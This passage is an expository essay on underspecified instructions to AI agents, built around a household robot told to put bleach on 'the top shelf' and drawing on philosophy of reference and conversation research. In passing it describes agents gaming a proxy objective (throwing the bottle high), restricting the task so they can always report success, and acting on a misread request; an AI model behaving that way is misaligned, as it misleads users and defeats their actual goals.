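# Underspecified goals and context-dependent reference in instructions to AI agents

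## What an instruction leaves open

People give short instructions and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. An instruction is *underspecified* when its words alone are compatible with several outcomes that the speaker would not rate equally. Philosophers have studied such gaps at least since Aristotle, who classified ambiguous expressions, mostly because they wanted to know how sentences get their meaning. Engineers took up the question when robots and computer programs began to act on ordinary sentences, since a machine that fills a gap wrongly can send money, delete files or leave something dangerous where a child will find it. Some AI safety researchers treat underspecified instructions as one case of the larger problem of telling a very capable system what people want from it.

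### The bleach and the seven shelves

A kitchen has a cabinet with shelves 140, 170 and 200 cm from the floor and a bookcase with shelves at 40, 90, 150 and 215 cm. A household robot can reach 180 cm. A toddler lives in the house. The toddler's father, with a bottle of bleach in front of him on the counter, tells the robot, "Put the bleach on the top shelf."

"The top shelf" could refer to more than one shelf. The highest in the room is on the bookcase, at 215 cm, but if the speaker is looking at the cabinet, he probably means the one at 200 cm. The robot can't reach either. The highest shelf it can use is at 170 cm, which he might accept if he had forgotten how short the robot is. Philosophers call "the top shelf" a definite description, a phrase of the form "the F". Something outside the phrase has to narrow the shelves in the room to a set with a single top shelf.

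The sentence also omits the purpose of the move. Most likely the father wants to keep the bleach away from the toddler. Then 200 and 215 cm are both good, 170 cm in the cabinet is probably good enough, and the bookcase shelf at 150 cm is a poor choice because the toddler could climb the lower shelves, at 40 and 90 cm, to reach it. But he may only want the counter clear for cooking, and then almost any shelf will do. Or he may be sorting the cleaning products, and the bleach belongs next to the detergent, wherever that is.

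The sentence also doesn't restrict what the robot does along the way. The robot could climb on a chair to reach 200 cm and leave the chair where the toddler can climb it. It could push the glasses off the shelf to make room, toss the bottle up, or set the bottle on the floor while looking for a step. The father would object to all of these actions, though he would be unlikely to think of forbidding them in advance.

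The gaps are related. If the robot knew that the father was worried about the toddler, the choice between the two highest shelves would hardly matter, and even the 170 cm shelf would serve his purpose, though it is not a top shelf. The robot would still not know what to do if it knew only which shelf he meant and couldn't reach it. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, similarly sorts the gaps in computer tasks into goal, context and constraint.

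### Models, agents and objectives

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. By itself, such a model only turns text into more text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an *agent* as a model plus "everything around it that lets it act". *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes the usual loop. A user types a request. The model picks a tool, such as a function that sends an email or edits a file, and fills in its parameters. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the user a question, or finishes.

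The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" only for the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the model receives, while Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. The wider sense is more useful for discussing instructions, because all the model's information about the kitchen comes through this software. Anthropic also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If a robot never asks about the shelf, the model may be poor, or the model may be good but the harness may not have included the arm's reach in its input. Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a sentence as input and returns motor commands.

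An *objective* is the quantity or criterion that a system's training or planning optimises. It differs from the *goal*, the state of affairs that the speaker wants. Suppose a designer scores the robot by how high the bottle ends up. This will usually get the bleach out of the toddler's way, but it will also reward the robot for throwing the bottle onto the bookcase. Bengio and colleagues call this failure goal misspecification, in which the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for the goal the developer intended.

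*Alignment* means getting AI systems to act in keeping with human intentions and values. Bengio et al. define misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. They add that whose intentions count (the developer's, the user's or society's) depends on the context. She et al. use "misalignment" more narrowly, for a single action that departs, without malice, from what the user wanted. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends him $30 instead.

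### Underspecification and its neighbours

An instruction can be unclear in several ways, which the literature does not distinguish. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* that robotics papers use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably and mostly overlook vagueness. The distinctions matter because a listener who can resolve one kind of unclarity by looking around the room may be able to resolve another only by asking.

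An expression is *ambiguous* if it has several meanings. "Wash the glasses" could be about tumblers or spectacles. The best-known test for ambiguity is to build an apparent contradiction and see whether it has a true reading. Gillon's *Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) sets out this test and its limits. "Those glasses aren't glasses" sounds odd, but someone pointing at a pair of spectacles could say it truly. Adam Sennet's *Ambiguity* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes a test that uses one word in two senses. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" has to mean "not dark" and "not heavy" at once. Grammar produces ambiguity too. "Put the bleach on the top shelf in the cabinet" may tell the robot to put the bleach on the cabinet's top shelf, or to take the bleach that is already on the top shelf and put it in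 the cabinet.

A *general* expression has one meaning that covers many things. In "Fetch a cloth", the word "cloth" covers both the clean dishcloth and the rag from under the sink, and "this is a cloth but it isn't a cloth" has no true reading. Aristotle's test gives the same result, because a single definition covers every case. The speaker may still care a lot about which cloth arrives. Sennet gives the example of ordering filet mignon, which doesn't specify cooked or raw. A customer who gets it raw in a restaurant will complain that this isn't what he meant, though he won't complain if a butcher hands it to him raw.

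*Vague* expressions have borderline cases. If the father says "put the bleach somewhere high", 200 cm is high and 40 cm is not, but you can know that a shelf is at exactly 140 cm and still not know whether it is high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives a second test, which separates vagueness from ambiguity. A speaker can settle an ambiguity by declaring which sense he had in mind, but he can't settle a borderline case that way, because nobody can make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. If the father adds "at least 160 cm", he is giving a new instruction rather than reporting what "high" already meant.

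In *context-dependence*, an expression's meaning stays the same while its referent, the thing it picks out, changes from one occasion to the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity* uses the stock example "I am hungry", which is about John when John says it and about Mary when Mary does. The test is whether the referent changes when the same words, with the same conventions, are spoken somewhere else. "The top shelf", spoken in the pantry, picks out a shelf in the pantry. So by the philosophers' standards the phrase is not ambiguous, even in a kitchen with two shelves it could refer to.

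Roboticists would usually call an instruction ambiguous if it could refer to more than one object. Sun and colleagues give the example of "Pick up the apple on the table" when there are several apples on the table. Sennet notes that people also use the word this way in ordinary talk, calling "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous if Jane has more than one sister. This usage does little harm as long as nobody expects to resolve the ambiguity by listing the senses of a word, since the senses of "apple" don't determine which apple the robot should take.

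*Missing information* is a separate problem, in which the listener understands the sentence but lacks a fact needed to act on it. "Pick up the toy car from under the table" has one sensible reading, but if the car is outside the camera's view, the robot cannot tell whether it is there. If the listener still cannot act once the reading is settled, information is missing. Sun and colleagues classify the toy car case as uncertainty and have the robot move and look. Looking won't help a robot that has been told to text the babysitter but doesn't have her number, so it will have to ask someone.

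*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for software agents, reserves the word "underspecification" for this kind of case, where a request lacks critical information and no one can complete it without obtaining that information. It uses "semantic ambiguity" for requests with several valid readings. The classification is based partly on how agents behave when they attempt the altered tasks. The study labels an omission outcome-critical, divergent or benign according to what the agents do and whether their outcomes differ.

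The broader definition from the start of this section covers all of these cases, as well as those where every word is clear but the instruction leaves something out, as with the chair and the glasses. Applying it means listing the outcomes that fit the words and asking whether the speaker would care which one came about. The father's instruction also leaves open which hand the robot uses to grip the bottle, but that doesn't count because he doesn't mind.

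She and colleagues define underspecification differently, as a request that, even with the available context, fails to determine a unique sequence of actions. In their example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do, and it pays. They are right that context settles much of what the words leave open, and that a request can be underspecified in one setting and well specified in another. Read strictly, though, their definition would make almost every request underspecified, since hardly any determines which hand to use. Defining underspecification by the words alone also separates how much the words leave open from how much of that the situation then settles.

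The tests are less clear-cut than the definitions. Sennet concedes that the joining test wrongly marks words like "I" and "this" as ambiguous, and that "that man is tall but he's not tall" can sound consistent if the second "tall" is stressed enough. A word can also have several of the properties at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "child" is ambiguous (anyone's offspring, or a young one), vague in the second sense, and general because it covers boys and girls.

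### Why the speaker could not simply have said more

Speakers can mean to exclude things they haven't thought of, which makes it hard to fault the father for not being more explicit. A note to section 70 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives an example. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, and his protest is true even though he had not thought about dice.

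If that is right, the speaker was not shortening a longer order he had in mind. The father in the kitchen did not silently rule out tossing the bottle. Telling him he should have said everything he meant is asking for a list of exclusions that does not exist. He could write one, but only by imagining what the listener might get wrong, and that depends on the listener. The list would be nearly empty for a human babysitter, but for a robot whose habits he doesn't know, it is hard to see where he would begin.

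Making an instruction longer adds words that have gaps of their own. Wittgenstein gives the example of defining "Moses" as the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt, which raises the same doubts about "Egypt" and "Israelites". Similarly, "Keep it out of the toddler's reach" doesn't specify whether it means reach from the floor or from a chair, or reach this week or in six months.

Had anyone asked the speaker about dice, he would have said no at once, so his dispositions seem to have fixed his meaning even if his thoughts did not. The same seems true of tossing the bottle. But a disposition to answer is not in the words, and the listener can learn it only by asking or by guessing well. Dispositions also don't settle every case. Wittgenstein says he could not acknowledge a sharp boundary that someone else drew around the concept "game" as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he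 had not wanted to draw one. Similarly, the father may have no view on whether the 170 cm shelf is acceptable when there is a folding step in the hall that the toddler can just about drag, until the question comes up. In that case, he could not have included the answer in his instruction, however candid he was.

Instructions can still be useful despite these gaps, as Wittgenstein recognised. "Stand roughly here" may work perfectly well. On his account, an explanation has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that somebody can imagine. He pictures a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door every time he opens it. Such a doubt is possible, but that gives nobody else a reason to share it. The father would have done well to say "in the cabinet, where the little one can't get at it", and most people would need nothing further. But no wording could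 have spared the listener from using any judgement, and a robot that is new to the house has to get that judgement from somewhere.

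## How the phrase "the top shelf" picks out a shelf

France has no king, so it is hard to see whom a person is talking about who says "The present king of France is bald." Bertrand Russell argued in *On Denoting* (1905) that the speaker isn't talking about anyone. On his analysis "the F" does not stand for a thing in the way a name does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) breaks his reading of "The F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. In logical notation:

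∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → x = y) ∧ Gx)

So someone who says "The top shelf is dusty" claims that there is a top shelf, that there is only one, and that it is dusty. The sentence about the king is false because France has no king, and calling it false doesn't require believing in a non-existent king.

### From statements to orders

Russell's analysis covers statements, but the father in the kitchen gave an order. The claims that a top shelf exists and that there is only one could stand outside the order ("There is exactly one top shelf. Put the bleach on it.") or inside it ("Make it so that there is exactly one top shelf and the bleach is on it"). A robot with a saw could obey the second version by cutting the cabinet and the bookcase down to 175 cm. The 170 cm shelf would then be the highest in the room, and the robot could reach it.

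Logicians call this a difference of scope, and it also occurs in reports of thought. If George wonders whether the Morning Star is the Evening Star, he may be wondering about a particular star he has in mind (the *de re* reading) or about whatever star fits the description (*de dicto*). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the same terms to explain what it means for a system to try to do what someone wants. Russell's theory allows both scopes, so something else has to rule out the saw.

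P. F. Strawson's reply to Russell, *On Referring* (1950), does rule it out. On his view, a speaker who says "the F" *presupposes* that there is exactly one F. The speaker takes this for granted and doesn't assert it or, when giving an order, ask anyone to make it true. If the presupposition is false, the speaker's statement is neither true nor false. In his 1957 answer, Russell imagined a country that bars from public office anyone who thinks it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. He thought most people would find "somewhat shifty" an atheist who took office on the ground that the sentence was neither true nor false.

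Judgements about truth have not settled the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people hesitate to assign any truth value to "The present king of France read *Anna Karenina*" but readily call it false that he wrote the book. Changing the topic can flip such verdicts even when the sentence stays the same. The better evidence against Russell comes from sentences that aren't plain statements. John may want the ghost in the attic to make less noise without wanting there to be a ghost. Moving the existence claim outside his wish doesn't help Russell, because it commits whoever reports the wish to the ghost's existence.

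Orders look like another case of this kind, and Strawson's account seems to fit them better. The father assumes that there is a top shelf. If there isn't one, the robot has not disobeyed him by leaving the bleach where it is, and it should tell him that there is no top shelf instead of reporting that it failed.

Strawson also held that people refer to things and that expressions by themselves do not. Cohen (2008) explains in *Strawson*, a set of lecture notes, that nothing inherent in a definite description makes it refer uniquely. The phrase "the top shelf" printed on a card doesn't pick out a shelf until someone uses the phrase to refer to one.

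### Unique among which shelves?

Vergauwen and Lam (2002), in *Incomplete Descriptions*, trace the best-known objection to Russell back to Strawson's sentence "The table is covered with books". On Russell's analysis, anyone who says this claims that the world contains exactly one table. The world contains many tables, so the sentence should always be false, yet people often say it truly. Philosophers call a phrase like "the table" an *incomplete description*, because its words don't single out one object.

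Russell conceded that people say "the son of So-and-so" even when So-and-so has several sons, but he thought "a son" would be more correct. The same correction doesn't work for "the table is covered with books". Someone who says "a table is covered with books" leaves out which table they mean, and identifying that table was the point of the remark.

The usual remedy is to require uniqueness only within a *contextual domain*, the set of things under consideration. Call the set C. Then:

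"the top shelf" = the x such that x is a shelf in C and, for every other shelf y in C, height(x) > height(y)

For the kitchen's seven shelves and a robot that can reach 180 cm, the phrase gives these results:

| Domain C | Shelves in C (cm) | The top shelf | Can the robot reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cabinet | 140, 170, 200 | 200 cm | No |
| The room | 40, 90, 140, 150, 170, 200, 215 | 215 cm | No |
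| Shelves the robot can reach | 40, 90, 140, 150, 170 | 170 cm | Yes |
| Bookcase shelves the robot can reach | 40, 90, 150 | 150 cm | Yes |

The same words with the same meaning pick out four different shelves. The robot also can't tell from the phrase when it has the wrong domain. If the father had said "the shelf", the robot would have known from the seven shelves in view that it needed a smaller set. But "the top shelf" picks out one shelf in nearly every set of shelves, and fails only if C contains no shelves or two shelves tie for the highest place.

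The domains in the last two rows are somewhat suspect. If the father doesn't know how far the robot can reach, he can hardly have meant the set of shelves within its reach. A robot that always restricts C to the shelves it can reach can always report success, and if it starts from the bookcase, it will put the bleach at 150 cm, above two boards that a toddler can climb. The 170 cm shelf may still be a sensible second choice, but the robot would be substituting one shelf for another and should tell the father.

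The dispute about uniqueness returns when two shelves tie for highest. Suppose the kitchen had a second cabinet, also with a shelf at 200 cm, and C covered both cabinets. No shelf would be higher than all the others. For Russell the description would fit nothing, and for Strawson the father would have presupposed something false, but the father would probably be happy with either of the two shelves. Some philosophers, including Peter Ludlow and Gabriel Segal, hold that "the" and "a" have the same literal meaning, and that "the" only adds a signal that the thing is already familiar in the conversation. On their view, if "top" is loosened to mean that no shelf is higher, either shelf satisfies the literal order. Their view fits the father's attitude rather well, and it also fits the many languages without articles, which use the same words for "a shelf" and "the shelf".

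### Where the domain comes from

The father never mentioned the cabinet. If C is the cabinet, it must somehow become part of what he told the robot, and there are three main accounts of how this happens.

Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó treat C as an unpronounced variable in the sentence itself. Their *Reply To Bach And Neale* (2000) claims that nouns always come with a domain index. Context gives the index its value, much as it gives "she" a value. *Language in Context*, which reviews Stanley's essays for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example "every vase is broken", by which a speaker normally means every vase in some limited range.

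Stanley and Szabó's best argument comes from sentences in which the domain changes within the sentence. One example is "In every room, put the medicines on the top shelf." A listener has to use the kitchen's shelves in the kitchen and the bathroom's in the bathroom. If context supplied one fixed set of shelves for the whole sentence, all the medicines in the house would end up on one shelf. The domain depends on "every room" in the way that "his" depends on "every boy" in "Every boy lost his coat". Grammarians explain "his" as a variable controlled by "every boy", and Stanley and Szabó infer that "shelf" carries a variable too.

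The word "top" gives some further support to the view that the noun "shelf" carries an index. To pick out the shelf at 200 cm, the listener must first narrow the shelves to those in the cabinet and then find the highest. Ranking all seven shelves first gives the one at 215 cm, which isn't in the cabinet, so narrowing afterwards leaves nothing. The restriction therefore has to apply to "shelf" before "top" does, and an index on the noun would achieve this. The argument isn't conclusive, since "top" might come with its own comparison set.

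Separate indexes also explain how "The dogs barked at the dogs" can describe two groups of dogs. But "I put the book on the book" is a problem for the theory. The two phrases need different domains, because a single domain containing both books would make both descriptions incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what independent evidence there could be that the domain shifts between the two uses of "book". Without such evidence, the shift looks like an assumption added to save the theory.

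Stephen Neale has defended an account that needs no variable. Stanley and Szabó, who argue for a variable in *On Quantifier Domain Restriction*, call his the "explicit" approach. On this account, an incomplete description is shorthand for a fuller one that the speaker could have given, such as "the top shelf of the cabinet by the sink". People asked "which top shelf?" can usually give a fuller description like this. Neale (2007), in *Heavy Hands, Magic, and Scene-Reading Traps*, treats incomplete descriptions as one of many cases in which a speaker's message goes beyond the sentence.

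Neale's strongest point is that phrases without "the" can be incomplete too. Someone who says "Everyone came to the party" doesn't mean everyone in the world, but nobody concludes from this that "everyone" refers to a particular person. A speaker can also use an incomplete "the F" without having a particular object in mind. A detective at a crime scene can say "The murderer is insane" without any idea who did it, and his description is as incomplete as "the table", since the world has many murderers. Whatever narrows "everyone" to the guests should also narrow "the murderer" to whoever committed this murder.

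Neale has trouble saying which words are missing. *Assertion and Incomplete Descriptions*, by Nathan Salmon, sets out Howard Wettstein's objection that a speaker who says "the murderer" need not have intended "Harry Smith's murderer" rather than "the murderer of Sally Smith's husband". In the kitchen, the father might accept "the top shelf of the cabinet", "the shelf above the plates" and "the highest shelf behind the white doors" as equally good expansions of what he said. The robot can ignore the differences as long as all three pick out the shelf at 200 cm. If somebody moves the plates, the expansions pick out different shelves, and the father may never have chosen one expansion over the others.

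Kent Bach takes the pragmatic approach, in which "the top shelf" literally means the highest shelf there is, and the listener works out that the speaker means something narrower. The best argument for this approach is its economy. People speak loosely all the time, so listeners already need a general ability to work out what a speaker means. If that ability can also identify the right cabinet, grammar doesn't need hidden variables to do it. Yogi Berra's remark about a restaurant, "Nobody goes there anymore, it's too crowded", lends Bach some support. The joke works because the audience can hear the unrestricted reading, on which Berra contradicts himself. A defender of hidden variables can answer that the audience has only given the variable a very large value.

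On Bach's account, the literal content of most household orders is absurd. Taken literally, the father's order would require putting the bleach on the highest shelf anywhere, perhaps in a warehouse. Bach can accept this because he holds that people rarely mean exactly what their sentences mean. But it follows that a robot that followed only the literal meaning of its orders would be useless, and that no one could fault it for disobedience.

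Of the three, Stanley and Szabó's account best explains "in every room", though a defender of Bach can say that listeners add "in that room". For someone building a robot, the accounts differ in where a mistake would show. A program that turns sentences into logical formulas with an open place for C can detect that the place is still empty. If the formula just reads "the highest shelf", it looks finished, and a later step has to detect that the father can't have meant that. None of the accounts provides a procedure for finding the value of C, which listeners work out mostly from what they share with the speaker.

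### "Top" and "shelf" can shift too

Even with C fixed as the cabinet, "the top shelf" can refer to different shelves, because the heights in the calculation depend on how the listener understands "top". For a standing cabinet, "top" normally means highest above the floor. If the cabinet is lying on its back while the father assembles it, all the shelf positions are about equally far from the floor. The listener then takes the direction from the cabinet instead of from gravity, so "the top shelf" means the one nearest the end that will be uppermost when the cabinet stands.

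The top can also depend on the viewer's perspective. People looking at a floor plan call the edge farthest from them the top, although the paper lies flat. If the father photographs the cabinet with his phone upside down and sends the picture to the robot, the lowest shelf, at 140 cm, appears at the upper edge of the image. A robot that ranks shelves by their position in the image will put the bleach there unless it first works out which way gravity pulls in the picture.

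It can also be unclear what counts as a shelf. Most kitchen cabinets have a flat upper surface where people keep vases and cake tins. Suppose this cabinet's is at 220 cm. If that surface counts as a shelf, it is the top shelf of both the cabinet and the room, and the answer is no longer 200 or 215 cm. Choosing a domain doesn't settle whether the surface counts, because that depends on what "shelf" means. A father who says "on the top shelf" of a cabinet with doors probably means a board behind them. If he meant the upper surface, he would more likely say "on top of the cabinet". A listener who knows he could have said that can take his not saying it as evidence that he meant a board inside.

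"Top-shelf" can also be an idiom. Bars keep their expensive bottles high up, and the phrase has come to mean "of high quality". "Get out the top-shelf gin" is a request for good gin, even if the bottle is on the pantry floor. The phrase is ambiguous in the strict sense, but grammar usually shows which meaning is intended. It tends to describe quality when it comes before a noun, but has to refer to a place after "put the bleach on".

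### The father looks at the second shelf

Now suppose the father has the cabinet open and is looking at the shelf at 170 cm, the second from the top. He has forgotten there is another above it. He says, "Put the bleach on the top shelf." The domain is the cabinet, so the definition picks out the shelf at 200 cm, but he seems to mean the one he is looking at.

Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, argued that people use phrases like "the top shelf" in two ways. In the *attributive* use, the speaker is talking about whoever or whatever fits the description. Someone who finds Smith's badly injured body may say "Smith's murderer is insane", meaning that whoever did this must be insane. In the *referential* use, the speaker uses the description to direct attention to a particular person or thing, and a name or a pointing finger would do as well. Someone watching Jones behave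 oddly at his trial for the murder may say the same sentence and mean Jones. If Smith in fact killed himself, the speaker in court has still called Jones insane, but the speaker who found the body has called nobody insane.

Donnellan applied the distinction to orders. Suppose someone says "Bring me the book on the table" when there is no book on the table but there is one beside it. If the speaker had a particular book in mind, the listener can fetch the one beside the table and ask whether it is the book he meant, and it may well be. But if the speaker has just heard that somebody left a book on his prize antique table, where nothing should be put, only a book on that table will do, and nobody can obey the order if there is none.

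If the father is using "the top shelf" referentially, the robot should put the bleach on the shelf at 170 cm, and this carries out his order even though the description is wrong. If he means whichever shelf is highest, the bleach has to go on the shelf at 200 cm, and the robot has to tell him that it can't reach that high.

Neither the direction of his gaze nor his belief that the second shelf is the top one decides whether his use of the phrase is attributive or referential. He might be looking at that shelf because the detergent is there. In one of Donnellan's variations, everyone in court believes that Jones is guilty, but the speaker calls the murderer insane because the crime was so horrible. His use is attributive even though he has a definite suspect, so he can claim to have been right if the real murderer turns out to be somebody else who is insane. A speaker can also refer to someone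 with a description he doesn't believe fits. A visitor who regards the man on the throne as a usurper can still refer to him by asking the man's followers whether "the king" is in his countinghouse.

A more reliable test is how the father would react if he learned about the shelf at 200 cm. If he would say "Oh, up there, then", he meant whichever shelf was highest. If he would say "No, this one", he meant the shelf in front of him. The robot can't observe how he would react, and his instruction is worded the same in both cases.

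Donnellan holds that a referential use can succeed even when the description is badly mistaken. If a speaker asks about "the man carrying a walking stick" and the man is carrying an umbrella, the speaker has still asked about that man. If the figure is a rock, Donnellan thinks the speaker has referred to the rock, though the question may then have no proper answer. Reference fails only if nothing was there, as with a trick of the light. By the same reasoning, if the father mistook a window ledge for a shelf, he has still told the robot where he wants the bleach, though the robot may have reason to warn him that a ledge is a poor place for it.

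Saul Kripke, in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), accepted that people use descriptions in both ways but denied that this refutes Russell. He distinguished *semantic reference*, which is what the words pick out, from *speaker's reference*, which is what the speaker is talking about. In his example, two people see a man in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other says he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, though they are talking about the man with the rake. Nobody would conclude from this that "Jones" has two meanings, and Kripke saw no more reason to give "the murderer" two meanings. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* illustrate the ordinary gap between what words mean and what a speaker means with someone who says that the cops are around the corner, meaning that it is time to leave.

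This is a good reply to anyone who says that "the" has two meanings, but Donnellan didn't quite say that. He thought the sentence was ambiguous in neither its grammar nor its words, and suggested at most a "pragmatic" ambiguity that depends on the speaker's intentions. He admitted that he had no argument for this beyond intuition. Michael Devitt and Marga Reimer challenge Kripke more strongly. They point out that speakers regularly use descriptions to talk about particular things, and conclude that a use so standard is part of the meaning. Anders Schoubye has replied that the same reasoning would give a referential meaning to most other words like "the", possibly even "every" and "no". Some philosophers reject Kripke's distinction altogether, as Bianchi (2019) does in *Speaker’s reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*.

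On Russell's analysis, a robot whose only goal is to obey should choose the shelf at 200 cm, regardless of where the father is looking. Strawson's analysis gives the same answer as long as C is the cabinet, since the cabinet has exactly one top shelf and the father's presupposition is therefore true. On Donnellan's account, the robot has to find out how the father is using the phrase before it can know what would count as obeying him. On Kripke's account, the words refer to the shelf at 200 cm and the speaker refers to the one at 170 cm, which leaves open which shelf obedience requires.

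That last question isn't about language, and it usually has an easy answer. The father wants the bleach on the shelf he had in mind, and he would be annoyed by a robot that corrected his description and then declared the task impossible. The answer is less easy if he is passing on a rule from the label, such as "store on the highest shelf". Then the wording states the safety requirement, and his glance at the second shelf shows only that he has misapplied it.

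## How listeners use shared context to find the intended referent

### What a cooperative speaker would have said

Most people would find the right cabinet without noticing that there was a problem. Paul Grice's account of how they do it is still the starting point for most work on the question. In lectures from 1967, part of which appeared as *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argued that people who talk to each other assume that they are cooperating. Under his *cooperative principle*, speakers contribute what the conversation needs at that stage, given its accepted purpose. He filled this in with four groups of maxims:

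- *Quality*: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- *Quantity*: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice mostly had statements in mind, but the maxims also apply to phrases that pick out objects. A father who follows Quality won't call the worktop a shelf. If he follows Quantity, he says "the top shelf" when that is enough for the robot to find it, and adds "of the cabinet" when it isn't. He also leaves out the colour, since a robot that hears "the white top shelf" may look for a top shelf in some other colour. Relation makes him unlikely to mean a shelf in the garage, and Manner makes him unlikely to say "the uppermost horizontal board".

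The listener can then reason from what the father left out, but this alone doesn't settle which shelf he meant. The bookcase has a top shelf too, so if he had meant that one, "the top shelf" would have been too little information, and he could easily have added "of the bookcase". He didn't, so he probably meant the cabinet. But he could just as easily have added "of the cabinet", so the same argument also counts against the cabinet. The listener needs some other reason to think the father could leave the cabinet unmentioned.

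### What both of them take for granted

The shared context is usually taken to be *common ground*, which is what speaker and listener both take for granted and know that they share. Robert Stalnaker's *Assertion* (1978) represents it as the set of possible situations compatible with what the participants jointly accept. When someone makes a statement and nobody objects, the situations in which it is false are removed from the set. If the father has just said that the bookcase is going to the charity shop today, the robot no longer has to consider situations in which the bleach will be stored on it.

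In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) argue that a speaker should use a definite description only with good reason to think that the listener can identify the referent uniquely from their common ground. In their example, Anne says to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre may have met a dozen men yesterday, but Jacques is the only one whom he and Anne both know he met, so she must mean Jacques.

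The father and the robot can't rely on a fact just because each knows it separately. Suppose the bookcase arrived this morning while the father was out, and he saw it through the window on his way in. The robot also knows about the bookcase but thinks he doesn't, so it will take "the top shelf" to mean the cabinet's. If the father realises this, he can't use the phrase to refer to the bookcase's top shelf.

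Two people could reason forever about what each thinks the other thinks. Clark and Marshall (1981) proposed that people use shortcuts instead, such as treating an object as shared if it is in plain view of both. Common ground also changes as people talk, and *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how partners have to keep track of it from moment to moment. For example, if Alan says "my dogs" to Barbara and means his feet, they have to reach the mutual belief that he is talking about his feet. Clark and Brennan call this process "grounding", which is different from symbol grounding, the question of how symbols come to be about things.

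### Twelve shapes without names

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how people build up common ground by having pairs of students talk about figures that had no agreed name. The students in each of the eight pairs sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

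One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the sixth round, the director just called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs made mistakes in only 2% of placements.

The matchers supplied some of the descriptions. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", the director agreed, and in the next round the director used the matcher's description. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

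Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this by a principle of *least collaborative effort*. Speakers try to keep down the total work that both people do, rather than find the shortest phrase that would be enough on its own, so a speaker may knowingly offer a poor description and let the listener help fix it. The experiment also tested this against a simpler theory, that directors only adapt their descriptions to the remaining cards. Fewer cards remain as a round goes on, so a figure needs less description to stand out. If this were the only reason descriptions got shorter, they should have shortened at the same rate in every round. They shortened by 4.6 words with each position in the first round but only 0.4 in the sixth, when the pairs had names that worked whichever cards were left. This is decent evidence for the principle, though descriptions that average eight words have little room to get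 shorter.

Some of the shortening might come from repetition alone, but Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated descriptions less than people who spoke to a partner who could answer.

The experiment is the standard support for the claim that people achieve reference jointly. However, the card order determined which figure the director was talking about before anyone spoke, and the matcher couldn't change that. The pair worked together to settle on a description and to reach a shared belief that the matcher had found the right figure. The results therefore show that *understanding* a reference is joint work, but not that the listener helps decide what the speaker is referring to. In the kitchen, the listener may sometimes help decide that too. If the father hasn't thought about which unit he means,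 and the robot asks "The one in the cabinet?" and he says "Yeah, fine", then they have chosen the shelf together.

According to the theory, people aim for understanding that is good enough for the purpose at hand, so a robot could reasonably accept more doubt about a sponge than about bleach. The theory also holds that listeners signal understanding when they carry on without objecting. A robot that picks up the bottle and sets off therefore signals to the father that it has understood which shelf he means, even if it hasn't.

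### The candle that the speaker couldn't see

The tangram pairs had plenty of time to sort out misunderstandings. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, used an eye tracker to study what listeners do in the first seconds after hearing a phrase. Each of the 20 participants sat in front of a grid of 16 slots filled with small objects, and a director on the other side told them which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so only the participant could see into them. Participants knew this and had played the director's part for one practice round. The director was a research assistant working from a script, which participants didn't know.

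In one grid, the participant saw three candles and the director saw two. When the director said "the small candle", he meant the smaller of his two, but the smallest of the participant's three was in a slot he couldn't see into. Another grid closely resembled the shelf problem. The director asked for "the bottom block", meaning the lower of the two he could see, while a third block sat out of his sight on the bottom row.

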